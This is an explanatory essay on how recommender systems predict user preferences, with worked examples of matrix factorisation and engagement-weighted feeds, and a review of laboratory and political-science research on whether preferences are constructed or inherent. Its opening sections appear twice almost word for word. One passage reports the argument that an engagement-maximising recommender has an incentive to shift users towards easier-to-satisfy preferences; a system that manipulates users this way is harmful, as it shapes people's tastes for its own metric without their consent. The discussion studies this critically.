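# Changing user preferences and the limits of prediction-based recommendation

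## What a recommender predicts and what it assumes about preferences

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks items for a person using predictions about that person. Recommenders order the films on a streaming service, the products in a shop's search results and the posts in a social media feed. Most learn from what people did in the past, and their designers usually assume that a person's preferences existed before the software began to measure them. Research in psychology, political science and computer science suggests that preferences and opinions also form and change while people answer questions, see things and hear arguments. If so, a recommender may partly produce the preferences it is supposed to predict.

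Ines, a hypothetical user, rates films on a film site and reads the news in a social media feed. The political scientists James Druckman and Arthur Lupia define a preference as a ranking of options that a person can treat as substitutes. Ines prefers a courtroom drama to a war film if she would pick the drama when either could fill her evening. Elicitation is any way of getting her to reveal that ranking, such as a star rating, a choice, a price or a click. Predicted liking is the recommender's forecast of how she will rate or respond to an item.

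### From a table of ratings to a ranked list

The film site keeps a table with one row for each member and one column for each film. Ines has rated perhaps sixty of the many thousands of films, so most of her row is empty, and the recommender has to estimate the missing entries. Collaborative filtering estimates them from the recorded behaviour of many people, without needing descriptions of the films. In its simplest form, it finds members who liked the films Ines liked and looks at what else they liked.

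A more accurate form is matrix factorisation. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains it with examples from the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. The software gives each member a list of numbers, the taste vector u, and each film a list of the same length, the item vector v. Systems of that period used about 20 to 100 numbers per list. Each position stands for a dimension along which films differ, and the software finds the dimensions from the ratings alone. Koren and colleagues could recognise the first two dimensions in the Netflix data. One ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

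To predict a rating, the software multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. This sum is the dot product, u·v, and it estimates how far Ines's rating of a film will be above or below the film's average. Suppose there are only two dimensions, one from escapist (negative) to serious (positive) and the other from talk (negative) to action (positive), and Ines's taste vector is u = (1.2, −0.5).

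| Film | Item vector v | u·v | Average rating | Predicted rating for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom drama | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26 | 3.1 | 4.36 |
| War film | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 | 3.9 | 4.22 |
| Car-chase comedy | (−0.9, 0.7) | −1.08 − 0.35 = −1.43 | 3.6 | 2.17 |

The site lists the drama first for Ines, although members on average rate it lowest of the three. If she is a harsh rater, a further correction lowers all three predictions by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

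The vectors come from fitting. The software searches for the values of u and v that make the following sum, taken over all the ratings it already has, as small as possible:

(r − u·v)² + λ(|u|² + |v|²)

Here r is the actual rating, measured in this example from the film's average. The term with λ penalises large vectors, which keeps a handful of ratings from having too much influence on them. One common procedure processes the ratings one at a time. Suppose Ines watches the war film and gives it 2.9 stars, a full star below its average. The prediction was +0.32 and the actual rating was −1.0, so the error is −1.32. The software then multiplies the film's vector by a small fraction of the error and adds the result to her taste vector. With a fraction of one tenth, and ignoring the penalty, u goes from (1.2, −0.5) to about (1.12, −0.61), and her predicted rating falls for every film that is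 both serious and full of action.

Even with a perfect estimate of her taste, her predicted ratings would contain errors. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a rating as the sum of the film's common appeal, the member's generosity with stars, the personal match between member and film, and noise. The dot product estimates the match. The noise includes the effects of mood, company and the evening, and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars, and no forecast can anticipate it.

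### Clicks in place of stars

Ratings are scarce because people seldom bother to give them. Chen and colleagues report that when the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate particular films, 98.8% of some 3 million prompts went unanswered. Behavioural data is plentiful and takes no extra effort from users. Platforms have therefore come to train on engagement, which is observed behaviour such as clicks and viewing time, and they often use it as a stand-in for liking. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates the best-known switch to around 2011–2012, when YouTube moved from counting clicks to maximising watch time and session length.

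## What a recommender predicts and what it assumes about preferences

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks items for a person using predictions about that person. Recommenders order the films on a streaming service, the products in a shop's search results and the posts in a social media feed. Most learn from people's past behavior, and their designers usually treat a person's preferences as existing before the software began to measure them. Research in psychology, political science and computer science suggests that preferences and opinions also form and change while people answer questions, see things and hear arguments. If so, a recommender may partly produce the preferences it is supposed to predict.

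Ines, a hypothetical user, rates films on a film site and reads the news in a social media feed. The political scientists James Druckman and Arthur Lupia define a preference as a ranking of options that a person can treat as substitutes. Ines prefers a courtroom drama to a war film if she would pick the drama when either could fill her evening. Elicitation is any way of getting her to reveal that ranking, such as a star rating, a choice, a price or a click. Predicted liking is the recommender's forecast of how she will rate or respond to an item.

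### From a table of ratings to a ranked list

The film site keeps a table with a row for each member and a column for each film. Ines has rated perhaps sixty films out of many thousands, so most of her row is empty, and the recommender has to estimate the missing ratings. Collaborative filtering estimates them from the recorded behaviour of many people and needs no description of the films. The simplest version finds members who liked the same films as Ines, then looks at what else they liked.

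Another form is matrix factorisation, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains with examples from the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. The software gives each member a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, called the taste vector u, and gives each film a list of the same length, called the item vector v. Each position in the lists stands for a dimension along which films differ, which the software finds from the ratings alone. Koren and colleagues could recognise the first two dimensions in the Netflix data. One ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

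To predict a rating, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. This sum is the dot product, u·v, and it estimates how far above or below a film's average Ines will rate it. Suppose there are only two dimensions, one from escapist (negative) to serious (positive) and the other from talk (negative) to action (positive), and Ines's taste vector is u = (1.2, −0.5).

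| Film | Item vector v | u·v | Average rating | Predicted rating for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom drama | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26 | 3.1 | 4.36 |
| War film | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 | 3.9 | 4.22 |
| Car-chase comedy | (−0.9, 0.7) | −1.08 − 0.35 = −1.43 | 3.6 | 2.17 |

The site lists the drama first for Ines, although members on average rate it lowest of the three. If she is a harsh rater, a further correction lowers all three predictions by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

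The vectors come from fitting. The software searches for the values of u and v that make the following expression, summed over all the ratings it already has, as small as possible:

(r − u·v)² + λ(|u|² + |v|²)

Here r is the actual rating, measured in this example relative to the film's average. The term with λ penalises large vectors, so that a few ratings do not have too much influence. One common procedure processes the ratings one at a time. Suppose Ines watches the war film and gives it 2.9 stars, a full star below its average. The prediction was +0.32 and the outcome was −1.0, so the error is −1.32. The software then multiplies the film's vector by a small fraction of the error and adds the result to her taste vector, u. If the fraction is one tenth and we ignore the penalty, u changes from (1.2, −0.5) to about (1.12, −0.61). This lowers her predicted ratings for other films that are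 both serious and full of action.

Even a perfect estimate of a member's taste would leave errors in the predicted ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a rating as the sum of the film's common appeal, the member's generosity with stars, the personal match between member and film, and noise. The dot product estimates the match. No forecast made beforehand can anticipate the noise, which comes from the member's mood, the company, the evening, and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars.

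### Clicks in place of stars

People seldom bother to give explicit answers. Chen and colleagues report that when the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate particular films, 98.8% of 3 million prompts went unanswered. Data on behaviour is plentiful and requires no extra effort from users. Many platforms therefore train on engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks and viewing time, which they often use as a stand-in for liking. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates YouTube's best-known change of target to around 2011–2012, when the company moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length.

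The feed where Ines reads the news works on the same principle at a larger scale. According to the code description X (2026) published for its For You feed, one model turns her history of likes, replies and shares into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and a dot-product search retrieves the closest posts. A separate model then predicts the probability of each of fifteen actions for each post, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting the author and reporting. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as muting and reporting. Some newer systems generate recommendations directly with a language model, but *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) keeps the separate user and item vectors because they make searching a very large catalogue efficient.

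The weights can determine which post ranks first. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Suppose Ines has a 20% chance of liking a sober report on the city budget and a 1% chance each of commenting on it and sharing it. The report scores 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.33. An angry post about the same budget has a 5% chance of a like, 15% of a comment and 5% of a share, so it scores 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 1.00. With everything else equal, the angry post ranks first, although Ines is four times as likely to like the report. Outsiders can rarely check the real weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined a 2025 release of X's code and found 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the public version, with the working values held elsewhere.

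Engagement carries some information about what users like, and the full formula that Brown reproduces also subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news. But users click on an item before they experience it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that the many one-star reviews from confirmed buyers show that a purchase can be weak evidence of liking. Viewing time can also increase without benefiting the user. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who puts on calm music in order to work. The platform gains from a longer session whatever it plays, but the listener gains only if the music stays calm.

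### What the prediction takes for granted

Suppose Ines watches the courtroom drama and gives it 4.5 stars. The site's owners will probably conclude that the software found a film for a taste she already had. To conclude this, they have to assume that her preference existed before anyone measured it, and that neither measuring it nor showing her films changed it.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, observe that matrix factorisation assumes a complete table of ratings, most of them hidden, whose entries do not change over time. An empty cell therefore stands for a rating that already exists but that nobody has collected yet. This fits an inherent preference, a disposition to like something that exists before the person has met the option or answered any question about it. It fits a constructed preference much less well, because Ines works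 out that kind of preference when someone asks her or when she must choose, and a different question might have led her to a different answer.

The assumption about measurement, which Adomavicius and colleagues call "preference independence", is that a rating depends only on the user's judgement of the item, not on the prediction shown on the screen. Designers rely on this because they use ratings both to check the last round of predictions and to train the software for the next. If a displayed prediction of 4.36 pulls Ines's own rating towards 4.36, the software's error will look smaller than it is.

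The assumption that exposure does not change taste is common but has exceptions. Koren and colleagues let the taste vector drift, so that a fan of psychological thrillers can become a fan of crime dramas a year later. But their equation makes taste a function of the date and has no term for what the site showed in the meantime. Lankireddy and colleagues list later recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method for maximizing long-run reward. These can treat the user's taste as a state that changes from one recommendation to the next.

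The forecasts can be accurate even if these assumptions are false. If Ines constructs her ratings in much the same way each time, her old ratings will predict her new ones. If months of angry posts have given her a taste for them, predictions of her engagement may well improve. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the software found her preferences or helped to create them.

### New information, altered answers and altered tastes

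Over one winter, the site shows Ines war films with high predicted ratings, and the stars she gives to war films rise from about three to about four. The site may have given her new information about her options, leading her to better war films that she had never heard of, while what she wants from a film stayed the same. The rise may instead be an expression effect, a change in the preference a person reports with no lasting change in what the person likes. One source of such an effect is preference pollution, the pull of a displayed predicted rating on the rating a person gives after consuming the item. Or Ines may have undergone a preference shift, a lasting change in what a person likes or favours, and would now choose a war film even without a recommender.

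These changes call for different responses. New information is much of what people want from a recommender. An expression effect distorts the data without changing Ines's preferences, whereas a preference shift changes the preferences themselves. But in each case the site records that it showed Ines war films and that she watched them and gave them four stars, and the fitting procedure moves her taste vector towards war films.

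Separating these explanations requires comparisons that ordinary records seldom contain. If hiding the predicted rating makes the rise disappear, the rise was probably an expression effect. If Ines still favours war films months after the site stopped promoting them, even among films she knew equally well before, a preference shift becomes more likely. The site also showed her those films because it predicted she would like them, so a simple comparison of recommended and unrecommended films in past data mixes the effect of the recommendation with the reason for it.

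Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. For each user, they took the 750 films the site was most likely to recommend and randomly divided them into films it could recommend, films that appeared only in survey questions, and films left alone. The surveys asked users what they expected of films they had not seen, before and after a recommendation. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. This is good evidence that recommendations affect users by giving them information, and obtaining it required random assignment and repeated questions. The experiment was not designed to show whether users' underlying tastes had changed.

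Also, even in principle, an observer cannot learn from behaviour both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it without making normative assumptions. This is a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, cited in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). Ines may click on angry posts because she likes them, or because she gives in to something she would rather avoid. With enough assumptions, past data become more useful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) estimates preference shifts from interaction histories, but it assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, and it tests the method on simulated users.

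### The pitfalls and two proposed remedies

A recommender that keeps choosing what it predicts Ines will like may offer her a narrower and narrower range, often called a filter bubble. This may also keep her from finding out what she likes. In the model of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), people learn their preferences from varied experience and may fail to learn them when their exposure is too concentrated.

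A recommender can also collect data that reinforce its own mistakes. Ines mostly rates films she chose, and she chose them largely from those the site showed her. If the software wrongly predicts that she would give musicals low ratings, it shows her few of them and collects few ratings that could correct the mistake.

The most serious criticism of recommenders is that they may influence users in unwanted ways. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender built to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and that this shift would look like success on the usual engagement measures. They add that nobody had yet measured how often this happens in practice.

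Two proposals for avoiding these pitfalls still use prediction but change what is predicted. The first is to predict what people will like. The site would rank films, including ones unlike anything in Ines's history, by how much she would value them after seeing them rather than by how likely she is to click. This might widen the range of films she watches, and the site would stop treating a click as proof of liking. The approach requires her preferences to be stable enough to predict, either because they are inherent or because she would construct them in much the same way on most occasions.

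The second proposal is to predict the persuasion effect, which is the difference between a person's view after a message and the view they would have held without it. If Ines opposes a congestion charge, the recommender would select the article most likely to make her reconsider, even if she would be less inclined to open it than one she agrees with. This proposal drops the assumption that exposure doesn't change preferences and uses the change deliberately. It requires an estimate of what Ines would have thought had she never read the article, which no record of her behaviour contains. It also raises the question of whether she consents, which depends on her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences, including how other people may change them.

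## Laboratory experiments on whether preferences exist before people are asked

Psychologists and economists have tested for more than fifty years whether preferences exist before anyone measures them, usually with gambles and consumer goods. They ask the same people about the same options in two different ways. If a preference existed beforehand, both ways should reveal it.

### Preference reversal

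The best-known test uses pairs of bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, matched a bet that nearly always pays a modest sum with a bet that less often pays a large one. The two have almost the same expected value, which is the average result per play over many plays. This was one of their pairs:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Expected value |
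|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky bet | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at pairs of bets, one safe and one risky, and picked the one they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play each one. A student who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later asked more for the risky bet. Researchers call this switch preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet.

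Because no money was at stake in that experiment and people tend to set selling prices high, Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran one version with buying prices and another in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The reversals became less frequent, but they still went mostly in one direction.

| Price requested | Students | Real money | Chose safe bet, then priced risky bet higher | Chose risky bet, then priced safe bet higher |
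|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest selling price | 173 | No | 83% | 6% |
| Highest buying price | 66 | No | 51% | 27% |
| Lowest selling price | 14 | Yes | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers alone cannot explain these figures. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. They calculated p(1 − p) from the observed shares of the four possible combinations of answers and got 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for the three experiments, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. Even with p = 0.5, which gives that maximum, mistakes would produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions.

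Their own explanation is that people follow a different procedure for each task. Because a price is an amount of money, someone setting one starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the risky bets and 7 cents below it for the safe bets. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The buying-price experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this account. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the risky bet carried the larger loss and only 34% of the time when it did not, but the losses had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices.

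In interviews after the real-money experiment, the experimenter tried to change the minds of 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. He told the other five how he could exploit them. Suppose a student prices the risky bet at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe one. The experimenter sells the student the risky bet for $6, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for $4. The student has lost $2 and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Three of the five changed an answer after hearing this, while the other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

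In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that they hoped to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. They considered many possible faults, including weak incentives, confusion, and students' distrust of experimenters who were psychologists. The reversals still occurred in their experiments, and real payments made them more frequent. Collins and James (2015) also describe the effect as robust to these variations, but they credit James Cox and Grether with reducing it. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Grether and Cox studied incentives, repetition and feedback both inside and outside markets.

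Druckman and Lupia caution against reading too much into reversals of this kind. The reversals do show, however, that people can rank the same two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them, and that neither ranking is obviously the real one.

### How people construct a choice

*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) gives a general account of such results. In this account, people have limited processing capacity, meaning they can hold and combine only so much information at once. They therefore often have no well-defined preference ready, and construct one with a decision strategy that suits the task.

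Suppose Ines is buying headphones. She scores three models from 0 to 10 on sound, comfort and price, with cheaper models scoring higher on price. Sound matters most to her, so she gives it a weight of 5, comfort a weight of 3 and price a weight of 2.

| Model | Sound | Comfort | Price | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 45 + 9 + 8 = 62 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 35 + 24 + 14 = 73 |
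| C | 5 | 7 | 10 | 25 + 21 + 20 = 66 |

If she uses weighted adding, she multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and buys B. If she uses the lexicographic strategy, she looks only at sound, the attribute that matters most to her, and buys A, which has the best sound. If she uses elimination by aspects, she sets a minimum for each attribute and goes through the attributes in order of importance, dropping every model that falls short. With minimums of 5 for sound, 5 for comfort and 8 for price, she drops A for comfort and B for price, and buys C. If she satisfices, she checks the models one at a time and buys the first that is good enough. When good enough means at least 5 on every attribute, she buys whichever of B and C the shop lists first. Her opinion of each model's sound, comfort and price is the same in every case.

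Bettman and colleagues argue that people select among decision strategies according to four goals: choosing accurately, saving effort, avoiding unpleasant feelings and being able to justify the result. Chen Xing's *Notes on (Bettman, Luce, and Payne 1998)* illustrates the role of feelings with a job that pays more but would take someone away from elderly parents. The person may refuse to weigh money against family and instead look for a reason why one job is clearly better.

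Effort is the easiest of the four to measure. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1989), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, broke strategies down into elementary steps such as reading a value, comparing two values and adding. A weighted sum of these steps predicted well how long people took and how hard they found the task. If each step counts equally, weighted adding takes Ines 26 steps: nine scores to read, nine multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. The lexicographic strategy takes her five, once she knows that sound comes first. When people are short of time or face a complicated set of options, they tend to move from weighted adding to strategies that take less effort. However, according to *Boundaries of Constructive Choice* (2021), people search less as a decision gets harder if they have both accuracy and ease in mind, but sometimes one of these goals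 is much more prominent than the other.

The other options on the page also affect which model people choose. Suppose the shop adds model D, which scores 8 for sound, 3 for comfort and 3 for price. A is at least as good as D on every attribute, whereas B and C both have worse sound than D. Adding an option like D tends to draw buyers towards A, an effect known as asymmetric dominance. One likely reason is that buyers can easily justify choosing A by pointing out that it is clearly better than D.

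Weighted adding is the same calculation as the dot product in matrix factorisation. The software can also reproduce the choices that the other strategies lead to, because a large enough weight on sound puts A first and a large enough weight on price puts C first. It would then fit a different taste vector to Ines for each strategy. A recommender that predicts her purchases well may therefore be reflecting the strategy that the shop's page encourages, and may show little about how much she cares about sound.

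### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked whether people know what even a simple, familiar product is worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers could lead to a real purchase, and the rules gave the students no reason to misstate their price.

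| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call this anchoring, which happens when a number people have just considered influences a judgement they make afterwards. The students still ranked the products consistently, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Yet students with high numbers offered more for the trackball than students with low numbers offered for the keyboard.

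Ariely and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 acceptable for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so she could accept or refuse either bottle at that price. But once she has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she is very unlikely to refuse the rare one at the same price, and she fits her later answers to the first. Someone who saw only the later answers would think she had a settled preference.

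The students may have been unsure what the products were like. The remaining experiments therefore used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants heard before pricing it. In one experiment with 132 participants, the experimenters asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then demanded an average of 40 cents per noise and the 50-cent group 60 cents, and the groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money when the noise lasted longer.

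In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each paired with a different hypothetical payment. Half got the amounts in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and half in the reverse order. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three amounts, but those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who started at 10 cents asked for 45. The first amount influenced their answers more than the most recent one. A rational person who treated the amounts as information would have weighted them equally.

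Ariely and colleagues also held auctions in which 53 students, in small groups, bid the payment they would accept to hear the noise. Bids converged within each group but stayed far apart between groups that had started from different amounts. The average payment per noise was 59 cents after a high starting amount and 8 cents after a low one. Bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions had also adjusted their bids to the market price. People in markets may therefore become more consistent partly by following one another.

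The anchor changed how much people charged to listen to the noise, but apparently not how they compared it with other annoyances. In a version with 90 students and longer noises, those with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers demanded $3.55. The students then ranked the noise against ten other experiences, such as just missing a bus or finding that a carton of milk had spoiled, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking.

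Later researchers found weaker anchoring. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), used the same manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found an effect that was smaller than the original and not statistically significant. They warned that a surprising first result has a considerable chance of being false, and showed that a few independent replications can greatly improve the odds that a finding is true.

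Across all the studies, anchors have a moderate effect on prices, smaller than in the early experiments, and real payments make no clear difference. The threefold differences in the table above therefore probably exaggerate how far an arbitrary number moves the typical buyer. Anchoring is more reliable for factual estimates. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated classic experiments on such estimates in 36 samples and found stronger effects than the originals. Effects on prices are larger when the anchor is not random, and the predicted rating that a site displays beside a film is not random. Other experimenters have measured the effect of predicted ratings directly.

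### The case for inherent preferences

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had discovered some of the best-known context effects, argued that his field had taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. His article *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) is about the difference between choosing a product and using it. A shopper who doesn't know how firm a pillow should be may choose the medium one because it sits between soft and firm, and a different range in the shop would make a different pillow "medium". But whether the pillow is comfortable to sleep on depends on the shopper's neck and sleeping habits, and hardly at all on the other pillows in the shop.

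Simonson accepted that context influences choices, but objected that much of the evidence comes from tasks in which people struggle to judge absolute values and trade-offs, and so rely on relative cues such as which option is in the middle. The design of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments strengthens his objection. They gave the bets in each pair nearly equal expected values, so that a small influence could change which bet people favored. Few people would reverse between a safe bet on $4 and a one-in-three chance of $400. Reversals among closely matched options are therefore little evidence of how often context overrides a strong preference.

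Simonson also argued that an inherent preference can lie dormant. People may be disposed to like something that does not exist yet, and discover this only when they encounter it. This would help explain why people take to some new products at once while others fail despite skilful marketing. If all preferences came from how questions are worded and shelves are arranged, a good enough marketer could sell any product.

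Drolet, Luce and Simonson (2009), in *When Does Choice Reveal Preference?*, propose that how much people rely on the compromise option as a shortcut depends on how much they like to think and how much mental capacity they have to spare. If so, a choice would reveal more about some people's preferences than others', and more about the same person's preferences when that person has more capacity to spare.

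The theory's weak point is that nobody can observe a dormant preference. If any lasting enjoyment counts as proof that the preference already existed, no result could count against the theory. A fair test would randomly assign shoppers to displays that steer them towards medium or firm pillows, then ask them a month later how they slept. If Simonson is right, their answers should depend on the pillow and the sleeper, and the display should no longer matter.

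### Experience, effort and memory

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that each side is right about a different stage of experience. Parents buying their first stroller may not know whether to want a heavy one, which seems stable, or a light one, which is easier to steer. A parent who has owned a heavy stroller knows that she wants a light one and how much that matters to her.

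To see whether practice has this effect, Hoeffler and Ariely had 39 students make 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. The students then rated all the ovens. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the chosen oven below another one in the same set. Violations fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six, even though the students were deciding faster. The improvement was statistically significant but modest. Choosing at random would have produced violations about 67% of the time. The last choices were also made closest in time to the ratings, so opinions had less time to change.

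In another study, Hoeffler and Ariely compared how different kinds of experience affect preferences. The 84 participants were presented with unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and payment. For the first 20 trials, one group only read descriptions of the noises, a second heard them, a third made easy choices, in which one noise paid more and was otherwise identical, and a fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the noises. Participants who started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences, and those who started with hard choices felt least sure. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices led to more stable preferences and easy choices to false confidence. The evidence for the difference in confidence is good, but the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of violations.

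In a third study, with 182 students, those who had chosen between two products were somewhat more certain how much each attribute mattered than students who had only read about them, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If effortful choice does help, a recommender that always shows Ines one obviously best option may leave her confident about tastes she has never had to work out.

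Consistency after practice does not prove that a preference was inherent. Ariely and colleagues point out that people who remember their earlier choices and stick to them will look consistent even if the first choice was arbitrary. Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish the process they studied from acquiring a taste. Most people find their first beer unpleasant, begin with light and sweet ones, and come to prefer bitter ones. This is a preference shift, because the drinkers' ideal changes rather than their ability to identify it. A recommender that relied on their early choices would keep suggesting sweet beer.

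Memory may explain why preferences are partly stable. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people form a preference by searching their memories for reasons, rather than inventing it each time or recalling a fixed one. The question affects which reasons they think of first. A homeowner setting a price for her house thinks first of its good features, while a buyer may think first of its faults. These early reasons make competing ones harder to recall. People with long experience have more to remember, but the wording of the question and the surroundings still affect what they recall. Weber and Johnson cite a supermarket that sold more French wine on days when it played French music and more German wine on days when it played German music. Later researchers have failed to replicate several studies of this type, so the size of such effects is uncertain.

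They also argue that measuring a preference can alter it. In one study they review, asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. An effect like that would mean that asking users for a rating or a stated interest also influences them slightly.

### What a recommender can forecast

Preferences are the most stable target for a recommender when people have plenty of direct experience and can perceive how the options differ. Ines has watched dozens of courtroom dramas and has often had to pick one over another. She probably ranks a good one above a dull one whether she gives stars, chooses from a row of posters or answers a survey. How people rank similar goods is also a better target than the value they put on each, since nearly all the students in the 2003 experiment ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever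 they offered for it. How much someone enjoys an item after trying it may be more stable still, if Simonson is right.

The preference being predicted is least stable when the category is new to the person, the options are closely matched, or the answer requires a trade-off between unlike things. Prices and scores on an arbitrary scale are also difficult because people have to translate a feeling into a number. In these cases, an accurate forecast may apply to only one form of question. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assessed two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who assessed the candidates separately favoured the one with the clean record. People who saw both together favoured the one with more jobs, presumably because 5,000 jobs is hard to judge without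 another figure for comparison.

The same problem can arise on a film site, because Ines rates films one at a time but picks her evening's film from a row. Software trained on her ratings might predict her next rating well and still be wrong about which film she will choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly concluded that researchers in their field should distrust any attempt to infer people's underlying values from prices alone or from choices alone.

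Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that analysts should estimate how far people are constructing their answers, and criticise popular methods for treating all stated preferences alike. Basic matrix factorisation does this too, giving Ines's rating of her fiftieth courtroom drama the same weight as her rating of the first opera film she has ever seen. A site could roughly estimate how far members are constructing their answers by asking a sample of them about the same films in two forms, such as stars and head-to-head choices, and checking whether a model trained on one predicts the other. For films where it does, the model has probably found something that Ines would recognise as her taste, but for the rest it has learned how she answers one type of question.

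## What political scientists found about how preferences form and change

Unlike people in a laboratory, voters rank candidates and policies over months or years, while parties, journalists and friends try to influence them. Druckman and Lupia reviewed the research on this twice, in *Preference Formation* (2000) and *Preference Change in Competitive Political Environments* (2016). Neither review covers recommenders, so applying their findings to recommenders is an inference.

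### From beliefs to rankings

According to the 2000 review, people form preferences by ranking options based on how they evaluate each one. Their evaluations rest on beliefs about what the options are like and what they would lead to. People form these beliefs by interacting with their environment, including through personal experience, conversation, news and the positions that parties take.

Suppose Ines opposes a congestion charge because she believes it would cost her $40 a month and shorten her drive by only two minutes. On a scale from −10 to 10, she rates the charge −3 and the current system 0, so she prefers the current system. A friend in a city with such a charge then tells her that journeys there became ten minutes shorter. Her evaluation of the charge rises to −1, but her ranking stays the same. Later she learns that the council would spend the money on her bus line. Her evaluation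 rises to +1, and she now prefers the charge.

Her original opposition formed the same way. When she first heard of the charge she had no ranking, and she reached one by forming beliefs about cost and traffic. Druckman and Lupia therefore treat forming a preference and changing one as closely related, and they ask researchers to find out how the interactions behind both work.

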